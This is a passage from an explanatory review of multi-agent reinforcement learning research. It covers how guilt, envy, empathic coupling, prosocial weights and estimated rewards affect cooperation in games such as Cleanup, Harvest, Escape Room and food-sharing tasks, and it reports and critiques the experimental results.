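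In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Guilt in all five agents helped only slightly. The lead that causes guilt depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so it is a noisy sign of overharvesting. Envy did much more to increase collective return, the number of apples eaten and how long the supply lasted. A single envious agent was enough, because it fined the agents that took too much.

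This policing wasted a lot of reward, since each hit with the beam destroys as much as 51 apples provide. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and note that people in laboratory experiments also lose a great deal to punishment. The guilty agents in Cleanup did not lose reward this way.

### When does a fine pay?

The weights show why an envious agent is so ready to fine. Take one of five agents with α = 5 and β = 0.05, and suppose that another agent's running total is higher by L. Counting only these two agents and the current step, the gap costs the envious agent (5/4)L = 1.25L. A fine reduces its own total by 1 and the target's by 50, which turns a deficit of L into a lead of 49 − L. The envy disappears, but the punisher has paid 1 for the fine and now feels guilt of (0.05/4)(49 − L). The fine is worthwhile if

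1.25L > 1 + 0.0125(49 − L)

This holds when L is above about 1.3 apples. With γλ = 0.975, a target reaches that lead by eating one more apple than the punisher about every 30 steps.

Fining becomes even more attractive when later steps are counted. The punisher loses reward for using the beam only once, but it avoids envy for as long as the gap would have lasted. If neither agent earns anything else in the meantime, the threshold falls to about half an apple. The other three agents make fining less attractive if they are level with the punisher or ahead of it, because using the beam puts the punisher 1 further behind each of them. This adds 3.75 to the punisher's loss and raises the one-step threshold to about 4.2 apples.

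The calculation does not depend on how the target got its apples, so an agent that finds a rich patch and harvests it carefully provokes the same envy as one that eats the last apple in a poor patch. Envy can therefore protect the orchard only to the extent that the agents who are ahead are the ones damaging it.

### Guilt and envy as an early warning

Fines and guilt change the reward for defecting. Hughes and colleagues propose that guilt and envy also help with temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action caused a present reward. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gains apples now but loses more much later, after thousands of other events. Learning that connection from the extrinsic reward is slow and unreliable. Guilt arrives as soon as the agent gets ahead of the others, and so does the envy that leads them to fine it. Hughes and colleagues compare this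 to an "early warning system".

They tested the idea by delivering the intrinsic reward late. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest. The delay doesn't change the size of each penalty, so an agent that could trace every effect to its cause would have much the same incentives as before. The lost benefit therefore suggests that the signal's timing matters as well as its size. But agents learn less from most rewards when they arrive late, because they connect them with the wrong actions. The experiment therefore shows that the signals have to be prompt, but it doesn't show that they work by standing in for distant consequences.

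Hughes and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of why each signal suits a different game. In the short term, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, which is less. If x of N agents cooperate and N is large, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. Guilt in proportion to the defector's lead over this average leaves it with

d − β(d − c)x/N

This is below c only if x/N is greater than 1/β. (The appendix swaps the letters α and β.) An agent therefore does better by cooperating only if β is above 1 and enough of the others already cooperate. A weight of 0.05 would never be enough by itself. With the running total, the effective weight in the example above was about 1.4 to 2, so an agent would do better by cooperating once about 50% to 70% of the group cooperated. This estimate is rough, but it fits the finding that guilt works only when many agents have it.

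Envy works the other way round in this theory. Hughes and colleagues assume that defectors lose more to fines than cooperators do, and that the fines grow as cooperators fall further behind the average. Fines therefore do most to make cooperation worthwhile when almost everyone defects, because cooperators are then furthest behind. This would help explain how one envious agent can change a selfish group. However, the theory assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors rather than deriving this from the envy formula. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents may avoid the punisher by cooperating, and that punishers may avoid fining one another because it could lead to retaliation.

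The order in which agents learn also matters. Guilt works only if several agents cooperate early in training, which Hughes and colleagues say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Harvest does have early defectors to punish, which policing requires.

### Weaknesses that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge

Hughes and colleagues admit that guilty agents are easy to exploit. An agent without guilt can eat while the guilty ones clean, and it has no incentive to help. In their results, they write that guilt needs "sufficiently many" guilty agents to work, but in their discussion they say it needs a homogeneous guilty population. Nearly all agents may therefore need to be guilty.

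The running totals also record only outcomes, not predictions. A lucky agent looks the same as a greedy one, which is a problem in games with a lot of randomness. An agent that has just done useful work has a low total even if it is about to benefit.

Someone has to choose how many agents are envious or guilty. Hughes and colleagues note that this choice matters most when the game favours some agents over others, and they expect a hybrid approach will be needed.

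### A re-run with larger groups

In the most recent test, Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents as a comparison for agents that estimate one another's rewards. They replaced A3C with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer actor-critic method, and let every agent see the whole map. They tuned the envy and guilt weights for each group size, then trained the agents from scratch eight times. The table shows the average results in Cleanup, with 95% confidence intervals for the collective return.

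| Agents | Collective return, plain PPO | Collective return, inequity-averse | Lowest return, plain PPO | Lowest return, inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 48 | 216 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 5 | 96 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 5 | 11 |

With three or five agents, the result of Hughes and colleagues replicates well under a different learning method, and the poorest agent also gains. With seven agents, there is no clear benefit. Tuning set the envy weight to zero for three and seven agents, which is consistent with the earlier finding that envy does not help in Cleanup.

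The tuning also showed that the useful range is narrow. With a strong guilt penalty, agents harvested nothing in any tuning run. Mohamed and colleagues explain that eating an apple gives an agent a big lead over a cleaner in past rewards, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too. Hughes and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem. In a related design whose agents estimate one another's rewards, adding a forecast of future rewards roughly doubled the group's return in Cleanup. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the method of Wei and colleagues also uses expected future returns, to which it applies a combined preference for altruism and fairness.

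Guilt also helped agents cooperate in a third game, Escape Room, where agents can open a door by pulling a lever. An agent loses 1 point for each pull, and the door opens only if at least half the group pulls at the same step. Every agent standing at the door then receives 10 points. Plain PPO agents never learned to cooperate. A group of five with guilt but no envy reached the best possible total, 17, in every run. The benefit again shrank in larger groups, and a group of ten inequity-averse agents averaged 3.8 out of a possible 45.

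In Harvest, seven plain PPO agents had a collective return of 211 ± 2, while seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 ± 4,576. The wide interval means that the runs differed enormously. Eight runs would give this mean and interval if one lost about 15,500 and the other seven earned almost nothing, and the group's Nash welfare of 0.2 fits this reading. A loss of 15,500 equals about 300 successful fines per episode, so it seems that most groups almost stopped harvesting and one fell into mass punishment.

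This contradicts the improvement that Hughes and colleagues found with envious agents in Harvest, but the two experiments differ in the learning method, the number of agents and how much of the map the agents could see. All seven agents in the re-run were also inequity-averse and able to retaliate, so the re-run does not test the most striking claim, that a single envious agent can police a selfish group. With nine agents, almost every social preference that Mohamed and colleagues tried led to large losses in Harvest, so the heavy fine may have caused the losses as much as envy did.

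### Agents with unequal opportunities

Equal rewards are a sensible sign of cooperation only if agents have equal opportunities. Demir and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the first prisoner gets −1 and the convicted prisoner gets −6. If only the convicted prisoner defects, the first gets −3 and the convicted prisoner −5. If only the first defects, the first gets 0 and the convicted prisoner −8. If both defect, the first gets −2 and the convicted prisoner −7.

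Adding the envy and guilt terms to these payoffs does not lead to mutual cooperation. The convicted prisoner is always behind, and defecting narrows the gap from 5 to 2 if the other cooperates and from 8 to 5 if the other defects, so envy adds to the existing reasons to defect. The first prisoner is always ahead, and with β above 1/3 prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. The first prisoner then gets −3 and the convicted prisoner −5, which is more equal than mutual cooperation but worse in total. The defector also gains at the cooperator's expense.

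Demir and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. The beam in this version removes its target from play for 25 steps and imposes no fine. With envy and guilt, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The high earners' rewards were spread well over the episode, which would look like successful conservation if the low earners were ignored.

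Inequity aversion had some benefits in these unequal games. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam but all earned the same per apple, it raised returns and reduced conflict compared with plain learning, though it widened the gap between the two types of agent. It also led to some cooperation in Coins, a game for two agents of different colours. An agent gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

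The remedy that Demir and colleagues propose is to compare each agent's running total with its own range so far:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)/(eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

In the prisoners' game, similar scaling gives both players 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so neither feels envy or guilt. Demir and colleagues also allow stronger social weights for agents with more influence on the environment, and let agents learn about others' totals from those they can see. Agents with these changes cooperated more and learned faster in the unequal versions of both games. A drawback of the scaling is that it removes the incentive to defect by treating a low earner at the top of its range as equal to a high earner who receives three times as much per apple.

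### The same weights in other games

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses inequity aversion as a baseline for another method, in which agents exchange rewards and penalties. Altmann and colleagues used the 2018 weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05, and ran each experiment 20 times. The inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game with two or four agents, they never did better than plain learners when the scale of the rewards changed during training.

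The failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows from the weights on guilt and envy. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the victim gets −3. In Altmann and colleagues' payoff matrix for inequity aversion, guilt lowers the defector's payoff to 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still much better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Guilt would need a weight above 1/3 to make cooperation worthwhile. Envy lowers the victim's payoff from −3 to −18, but the victim cannot fine the defector.

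In the coin game, the only way to punish another agent is to take its coins, which is also how agents defect. Taking a coin gives an agent a reward of 1 and, if it is behind, narrows the gap with the other agent by 3, so strong envy is more likely to encourage defection than to deter it.

The formula gives little reason to expect the changing scale of the rewards to cause trouble, though Altmann and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to it. Doubling every reward also doubles every gap and every penalty, so an inequity-averse agent should still prefer the same actions. They also normalised returns within each stage of training, which should remove most of any remaining effect of scale. More likely, weights tuned for Cleanup and Harvest do not suit games that lack two of their features: penalties that build up over many steps, and a beam that lets an agent give up a little reward to take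 away much more from another.

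## Is it enough to observe another agent's distress, or must an agent share it?

Guilt gives an agent a reason to help a partner only while the agent is ahead, and envy gives it none. Empathy does not depend on who is ahead. Cognitive empathy is knowing or estimating another agent's internal state, and affective empathy is having one's own internal state changed by it. Each can occur without the other. A doctor may recognise a patient's pain without sharing it, and a baby may cry because another baby is crying without knowing what is wrong. In experiments with agents that have an artificial version of hunger, only affective empathy led agents to help each other, but the researchers' definition of reward made that result almost inevitable.

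### Reward as relief from need

Animals keep internal variables such as energy and temperature close to a set point, a process called homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin proposed, an agent has similar variables and earns reward by bringing them closer to their set points. The distance from the set point determines the agent's drive D, and the reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

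r(t+1) = β(D(t) − D(t+1))

Here β only scales the reward and is unrelated to guilt. Suppose the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. If a meal raises the agent's energy from −0.5 to −0.4, the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the reward is 9. The same meal gives a reward of only 1 when the agent's energy is −0.1, and a reward of −1 when it is 0, because the agent has then overeaten.

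An agent whose energy falls from −0.4 to −0.5 loses 9 in reward and earns the same 9 back when it eats again, so it cannot profit by starving itself first. Because of discounting, it does best by staying close to the set point throughout. Once it reaches the set point, the highest total reward it can get from then on is zero.

### Sharing food through a mesh

De Waal found that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh share food when only one can reach it. Yoshida and Man turned this into a simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

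One agent, the Possessor, always has access to food. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy turns Low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays Low until the agent eats. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low.

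Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

- none: it observes only its own energy and is rewarded only for its own homeostasis
- cognitive: it also observes the Partner's energy, but its reward is the same
- affective: it does not observe the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive is coupled to its own
- full: it has both the observation and the coupling

The coupling adds half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

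D = D_possessor + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5

In 20 training runs of each kind, only the coupled Possessors learned to keep both agents alive for long. The others rarely passed food. A Partner that never receives food lasts about 15 steps on average, assuming it is equally likely to start with High or Low energy. Affective Possessors could not tell when the Partner was hungry, so they passed food often and gave it more than it needed. Full Possessors were more selective, passing food more often when the Partner's energy was Low.

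The result was the same in two environments where agents had to move. The first was a row of five squares, with the Partner trapped at the left end and food at the right end. Energy fell by 0.003 per step and a meal restored 0.1, so each agent needed a meal about every 33 steps. The Possessor had enough time to help, since it could carry a meal to the Partner, return to the food and eat its own meal in about 12 steps. Even so, Possessors without coupling let the Partner starve.

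The second environment was an open field in which both agents could move, eat and pass food. An agent could no longer move if its energy fell below −0.7 or if an occasional accident disabled it, and it then depended on its partner to bring it food. In one recorded example, a coupled agent collected food and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to do this, even when they could observe their partner's energy.

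### Why observation alone made no difference

In the food-sharing task, eating always keeps the Possessor's energy High, while passing carries a 10% risk that it will turn Low. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is therefore always best for a Possessor concerned only with its own homeostasis. This is true whatever state the Partner is in, so observing that state in the cognitive condition cannot improve the Possessor's choices.

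A selfish Possessor with High energy has no reason to keep the Partner alive. The episode ends if the Partner starves, but the Possessor has no further reward to gain from continuing. If the reward were instead one point for every step survived, a selfish Possessor would have to feed the Partner to keep earning points, and observing the Partner's energy would help it choose the right moment. Cognitive empathy would probably be enough in that case, even with the same two agents and the same rules about food. Yoshida and Man did not run this version.

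The rules of the open field discourage selfish agents from helping, even though an agent that rescues its partner might later need rescuing itself. This makes the open field a less useful test than it first appears. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from them as long as its partner is disabled. If it leaves the partner alone, the partner starves within about 300 steps and the episode ends without any loss to the survivor. Rescuing the partner would expose the agent to accidents again.

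Even without this rule, agents would have little reason to expect help in return. Each agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99, so a future accident counts for only about 5% as much as one happening now.

It is also easy to see why coupling works. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

r = (the Possessor's own homeostatic reward) + 0.5 × (the Partner's homeostatic reward)

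This is a social preference of the kind described earlier. In the food-sharing task, a weight w of 0.5 is more than enough to make passing the better choice. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, eating leaves the Partner's drive 2.94 higher than passing would, which the Possessor counts as 2.94w. Passing avoids this but adds a 10% risk of the same increase in the Possessor's own drive, or 0.294 on average. Even if the Possessor looks only one step ahead, it does better by passing whenever w is above 0.1.

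The experiments therefore show that when helping does not benefit an agent, it needs some stake in its partner's welfare before it will help, but not that this stake has to be a shared emotion. A direct bonus for feeding the Partner would also work, and a strong enough guilt penalty presumably would too. The name "affective empathy" also overstates the coupling, which changes only how the Possessor's reward is calculated. The Possessor's energy does not fall when the Partner goes hungry.

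Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to build something closer to shared distress. The agent chooses actions by predicting its own internal state, which the partner's distress affects, and has no separate reward for the partner's welfare. In a one-step food-sharing task, the best action switched from eating to passing once the coupling strength reached about 0.91, though the amount of coupling an agent needs varies widely with the task. In a longer task, agents that could observe the partner's state but weren't coupled to it behaved just as they did without that information, while coupled agents fetched food, carried it to the partner and passed it over.

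Sanyal also found that the coupled agents stopped helping when the coupling was turned off or the partner signal was shuffled, while sham damage had no effect. This is good evidence that helping depended on the partner's actual distress. But the partner's distress is part of the internal state that the agent regulates, so reducing it is still part of the agent's objective. Sanyal's design therefore produces the same kind of preference in a different way. Coupling also did not guarantee a rescue when agents used up energy faster. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy or altruism.

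None of these experiments includes a task in which an agent benefits later from helping its partner. In such a task, a selfish agent might learn to help when it sees that its partner is in need, so coupling might be unnecessary.

### Reading a partner's display

In the first experiments, the simulation gave coupled agents their partner's exact energy level. Animals have to infer another's internal state from its face, voice and posture. Yoshida and Man (2025) therefore gave each agent an outward display, a set of five numbers that a small fixed neural network computes from the agent's energy. The network's weights are random, so the display has no obvious meaning, but both agents have the same network.

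The Possessor has access to both its own energy and its own display, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy from the display. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's display, estimates the Partner's energy and drive, and uses the estimated drive in the coupling formula.

The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the five-square environment, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. An untrained decoder has random weights.

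| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the display, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, sees the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner starves after about 333 steps if it starts at the set point and never eats, so the uncoupled Possessors in the top two rows gave essentially no help. With coupling and a trained decoder, the agents survived six to eight times as long.

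Coupling also worked to some extent with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain. They suggest that this may be because energy is a continuous quantity here, since they did not see the effect in the food-sharing task. One possible explanation is that a random decoder still responds to the display. In some runs, its estimate of the Partner's drive may happen to fall when the Partner eats, which is enough to reward feeding. The wide confidence intervals fit this explanation, since they indicate that survival varied a great deal between runs. If this is right, an agent can be helpful without understanding its partner, as long as its inaccurate estimate happens to fall when the partner eats.

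The method relies on the two agents having similar bodies. If the Partner's network produced a different display for the same energy level, the Possessor would misread it, even while reading its own display perfectly. Yoshida and Man defend the assumption by comparing the agents to animals of one species, which express their internal states in similar ways. The assumption would be harder to defend for a robot interpreting a person. The displays are also automatic, so the Partner cannot fake distress.

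### When caring about a partner pays

In the food-sharing task, the Possessor gives up some of its own comfort to help. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied games in which caring about a partner can be profitable for the agent itself. Their rule is

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 gives its own and its partner's rewards equal weight. (This α is unrelated to the weight on envy.) Yoshida and Man's coupling gives the partner half as much weight as the agent itself, which corresponds to α = 1/3.

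Suppose that two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, and a forager always gets 1. A hunter who goes after stag alone is gored and loses 3. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 80% confident that its partner will hunt too. For an agent with α = 0.5, the threshold is 40%, because it also considers the harm to its partner if it forages and the partner hunts alone. As the loss from being gored grows, the selfish agent's threshold approaches 100%, while the other agent's stays below 50%.

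A pair of learners is therefore more likely to settle on hunting, which gives both the higher payoff, if one of them is prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if either agent's α is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome that learning will settle on. For payoffs like those above, however, α must be 1, because hunting does not benefit a partner who is foraging. They mostly used α = 0.5, which makes joint hunting more likely but does not guarantee it.

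In their experiments with these payoffs and various penalties for hunting alone, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected group, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

The results also varied in games on a small grid. In one, also called Harvest but unrelated to the game described earlier, an agent gets 1 point for picking a young plant, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. A single prosocial agent helped because its waiting for plants to mature made it easy for the other agent to learn to wait. Having one prosocial agent made little difference in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moves towards the nearest agent. Early in training, the agent being chased tends to run into the stag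 alone, so it learns to avoid the stag even if it is prosocial.

In a game where five players each choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent does worse than a selfish one if its partner does not adapt, and that its partner may exploit it in a social dilemma.

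### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Prosocial rewards require knowing what the partner receives. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) avoided this by having an agent imagine swapping places with the other. The agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the values of actions by Q-learning. After each step, it constructs the state in which it and the other agent have exchanged positions and checks how valuable that state would be for itself. It then learns a combined value,

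β × (own value) + (1 − β) × (value of the swapped position)

where β is the agent's selfishness. Bussmann and colleagues treat the imagining as empathy and the choice of β as a separate matter of ethics. The distinction also applies to Yoshida and Man's experiments. Observing the Partner's energy corresponds to the first part, and the coupling weight w to the second.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, a robot shared a room with a randomly moving cat. The robot earned 1 point for each step it kept working, and either could harm the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because a selfish robot that harmed the cat removed the only danger in the room.

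In the second, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1, and each further one 0.1 less. Taking all nine would therefore give one collector 5.4, while a split of five and four would give the two a total of 7.4. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human.

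Swapping positions assumes that the other agent wants the same things. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. They also had to program the swap by hand and give the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight. Like Yoshida and Man's decoder, the method uses the agent's knowledge of itself to understand the other, so it works only to the extent that the two are alike.

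Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped the assumption of shared goals. Their agent infers what the other agent wants from its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. But wanting what another agent wants can be dangerous. If the other is a predator, a sympathetic agent would put a positive value on being eaten. The agent therefore learns from

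β × (own reward) + (1 − β) × (other's inferred reward)

with a selfishness β that changes with the situation. It compares how good the next state is for each agent. If the state is much better for the other agent, β rises towards 1, and if it is much worse for the other, β falls towards 0. The effect is similar to guilt, which also gives weight to others when the agent is ahead. Unlike envy, however, the rule never makes an agent value another's loss.

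In Senadeera and colleagues' Pacman experiments, the learning agent had to eat all the pellets while a ghost tried to kill it. Special pellets briefly let it harm the ghost for a reward of 50. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and still won more games. The researchers suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. In the smallest maze, β averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pacman.

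With the setting used, the formula should keep β between 0.27 and 0.73 if the agent correctly predicts the possible next states. The second number, 0.86, is above that range, which suggests that the agent often failed to foresee how bad being killed would be. This error pushed the agent towards protecting itself, so it may have been harmless here.

In another game, the learning agent could give up 1 point to open a door for an agent that needed to get through. A selfish agent had no reason to do this, but the sympathetic agent usually opened the door and still finished its own task. It opened the door somewhat less often when the other agent benefited only later. In that version, the sympathetic agent also inferred that the other agent disliked it when the sympathetic agent ate its own pellets. Making the sympathetic agent more sensitive to differences in welfare then led it to finish its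 task less often. *EMOTE* (2023) keeps this way of inferring rewards but changes how the agent models the other agent.

### When everyone in a group is altruistic

These methods were all tested in small groups or on one learner with a fixed or passive companion. In a larger group where every agent puts others first, some agents still have to accept the benefits. McKee and colleagues studied this problem using social value orientation, a target angle that sets how much others should earn relative to the agent. They trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, drawing five at a time to play together. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

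| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

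(The equality scores in Cleanup mean little where the return is close to zero.)

The uniform altruists, with a target of 90°, earned a lot in HarvestPatch but shared it very unequally. Their equality score was 0.29, the same as if 29% of the agents had divided everything equally and the rest had received nothing. McKee and colleagues explain that most altruists worked for the others, while a few specialised in taking the rewards, against their own preferences. An altruist meets its target only if it earns nothing while the others prosper, so they cannot all meet their targets at once.

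Mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided most of this inequality and had by far the highest return in Cleanup. To see how, McKee and colleagues examined one successful population in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and to keep their distance from others, which prevented overcrowding. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

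McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But the two sets of populations also differed in their mean targets. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the good results at that mean could come from the agents being somewhat less than fully altruistic. At 45°, the only mean both sets shared, mixing raised the collective return by 98 in HarvestPatch and 5 in Cleanup, both less than the standard deviations of the mixed populations' returns. Training uniform populations at 75° would show how much of the improvement is due to diversity.

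## Do the signals work when agents cannot see each other's rewards?

Most of the social preferences described so far take other agents' rewards as an input. A guilty agent in Cleanup compares its own running total of rewards with everyone else's. A simulation can supply these totals because the program that runs the game also assigns the rewards, but agents outside a simulation rarely have access to them. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, who have no reason to tell one another what their cars are trying to achieve.

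Some of the empathic agents managed without seeing a partner's rewards by decoding its display or imagining themselves in its position. Mohamed and colleagues tested the question more directly by training agents with the same social preferences in the same games, with and without access to the others' rewards.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

In their method, each agent sees only its own reward. During training, it also receives a record of what every other agent observed and did. From its own experience, agent i learns a model fᵢ that predicts the reward for an observation o, an action a and the next observation o′. It then applies this model to the record of agent j:

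r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

If eating an apple has always earned an agent a reward of 1, it assumes that any other agent that eats an apple also earns 1. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference. The estimate matches the other agent's true reward only if all agents earn the same reward for the same events and the record shows those events.

An agent that specialises can lose this ability. If it spends all its time cleaning, it stops eating apples, and its model may become worse at predicting the reward for eating them. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them. It also ignores its social preference for the first 20,000 steps, while the model is still inaccurate.

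The estimates replace the true rewards in the running totals. The experiments cover inequity aversion, the weighted-sum version of social value orientation, and a simple form of benevolence that adds a multiple of the other agents' average total to the agent's reward.

To credit a cleaner with the apples that are about to grow for it, one version of the method adds a look-ahead to the running total:

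xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′)

Here eᵢⱼ is agent i's estimate of agent j's running total, Vᵢ is agent i's own critic, and w puts the two on the same scale. The second term is what agent i would expect to earn in agent j's position.

### In the reward or in the policy update

An agent can add the resulting social term to its reward, as the original inequity-averse agents did, or leave its reward alone and use the estimates to weight its policy updates. In the second case, it scores each step that another agent takes with the temporal-difference error it would have had in that agent's place:

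δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

A benevolent agent then multiplies each policy update by the sum of its own advantage and α times the others' average score. For example, if an agent strips a patch in Harvest, the others' positions lose value, their scores turn negative, and the agent becomes less likely to do so again. The full method also takes later steps into account and puts all the scores on a common scale.

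Inequity aversion works badly in the policy update. Agents that used it this way never got out in Escape Room, a game where some agents must accept a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. Being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores. It carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to give up its lead.

Benevolence works in the policy update, but its effect weakens as the group grows because each agent averages over all the others. In Escape Room, benevolent agents earned 31 of a possible 45 in groups of ten and nothing in groups of twelve. Agents with social value orientation did worse there even in groups of five, earning 4.7, compared with 14.9 when using true rewards. The update rule limits how much weight social value orientation can put on others.

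### Where estimates were good enough

The table compares the best self-referenced versions of benevolence and inequity aversion with agents that see the true rewards. Benevolent agents use the estimates in the policy update, and inequity-averse agents use them in the reward, with the look-ahead. Escape Room and Cleanup have five agents and Harvest has seven. All figures are averages over eight runs.

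| Agents | Escape Room: collective return | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: lowest return | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
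| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Escape Room, agents that estimated each other's rewards did as well, or nearly as well, as agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that has reached the open door has learned that this earns a reward of 10, and it estimates the same reward for another agent that gets there. In groups of two to twelve, at least one self-referenced version always reached the best possible total. But with five or more agents, only two or three of the 16 versions came close, so a designer has to search for one that works.

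In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, even though they had less information. The look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return, explains much of the difference. Without it, their return was below the 964 that agents with true rewards earned, also without look-ahead. The gain with five agents therefore seems to come from anticipating the cleaners' future apples. A fairer comparison would give both groups the look-ahead.

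The results for other group sizes are harder to explain. With three agents, those using true rewards did better, with a collective return of 820 against 664 for self-referenced agents. With seven, agents with true rewards reached 345, while self-referenced agents reached 1,006 with the look-ahead and 1,069 without it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate the differences between agents, which matters more when there are more agents to compare, but they did not isolate this effect. The self-referenced agents also began training without guilt and ended with a stronger guilt weight (0.1 instead of 0.03), so the cause remains uncertain.

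Harvest is the exception, because agents with true rewards produced the most. Benevolent agents reached 657 with true rewards and 416 with estimates, and agents with social value orientation reached 744 with true rewards. The estimates were weakest in this game. The reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for a different purpose. The beam's penalty also dominated the model's training, because the model learns by reducing its squared error, and missing a penalty of 50 counts 2,500 times as much as missing an apple worth 1.

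Most of the group gained little from the extra apples. With true rewards, one benevolent agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and Nash welfare fell to 6, compared with 36 for the self-referenced agents and 30 for plain PPO.

The self-referenced agents seemed to learn restraint, since they ate their apples at step 195 on average, while plain PPO agents ate theirs at step 46. But Mohamed and colleagues also trained a control group that ignored the other agents and only rescaled its own reward. Its collective return was 302 ± 64, against 416 ± 86 for the self-referenced agents, and these intervals overlap. The control group also had the highest Nash welfare of any group (42), and its poorest agent did better than the poorest agent in any other group (31). The evidence that concern for others taught the agents restraint is therefore weaker than it appears from the comparison with plain PPO.

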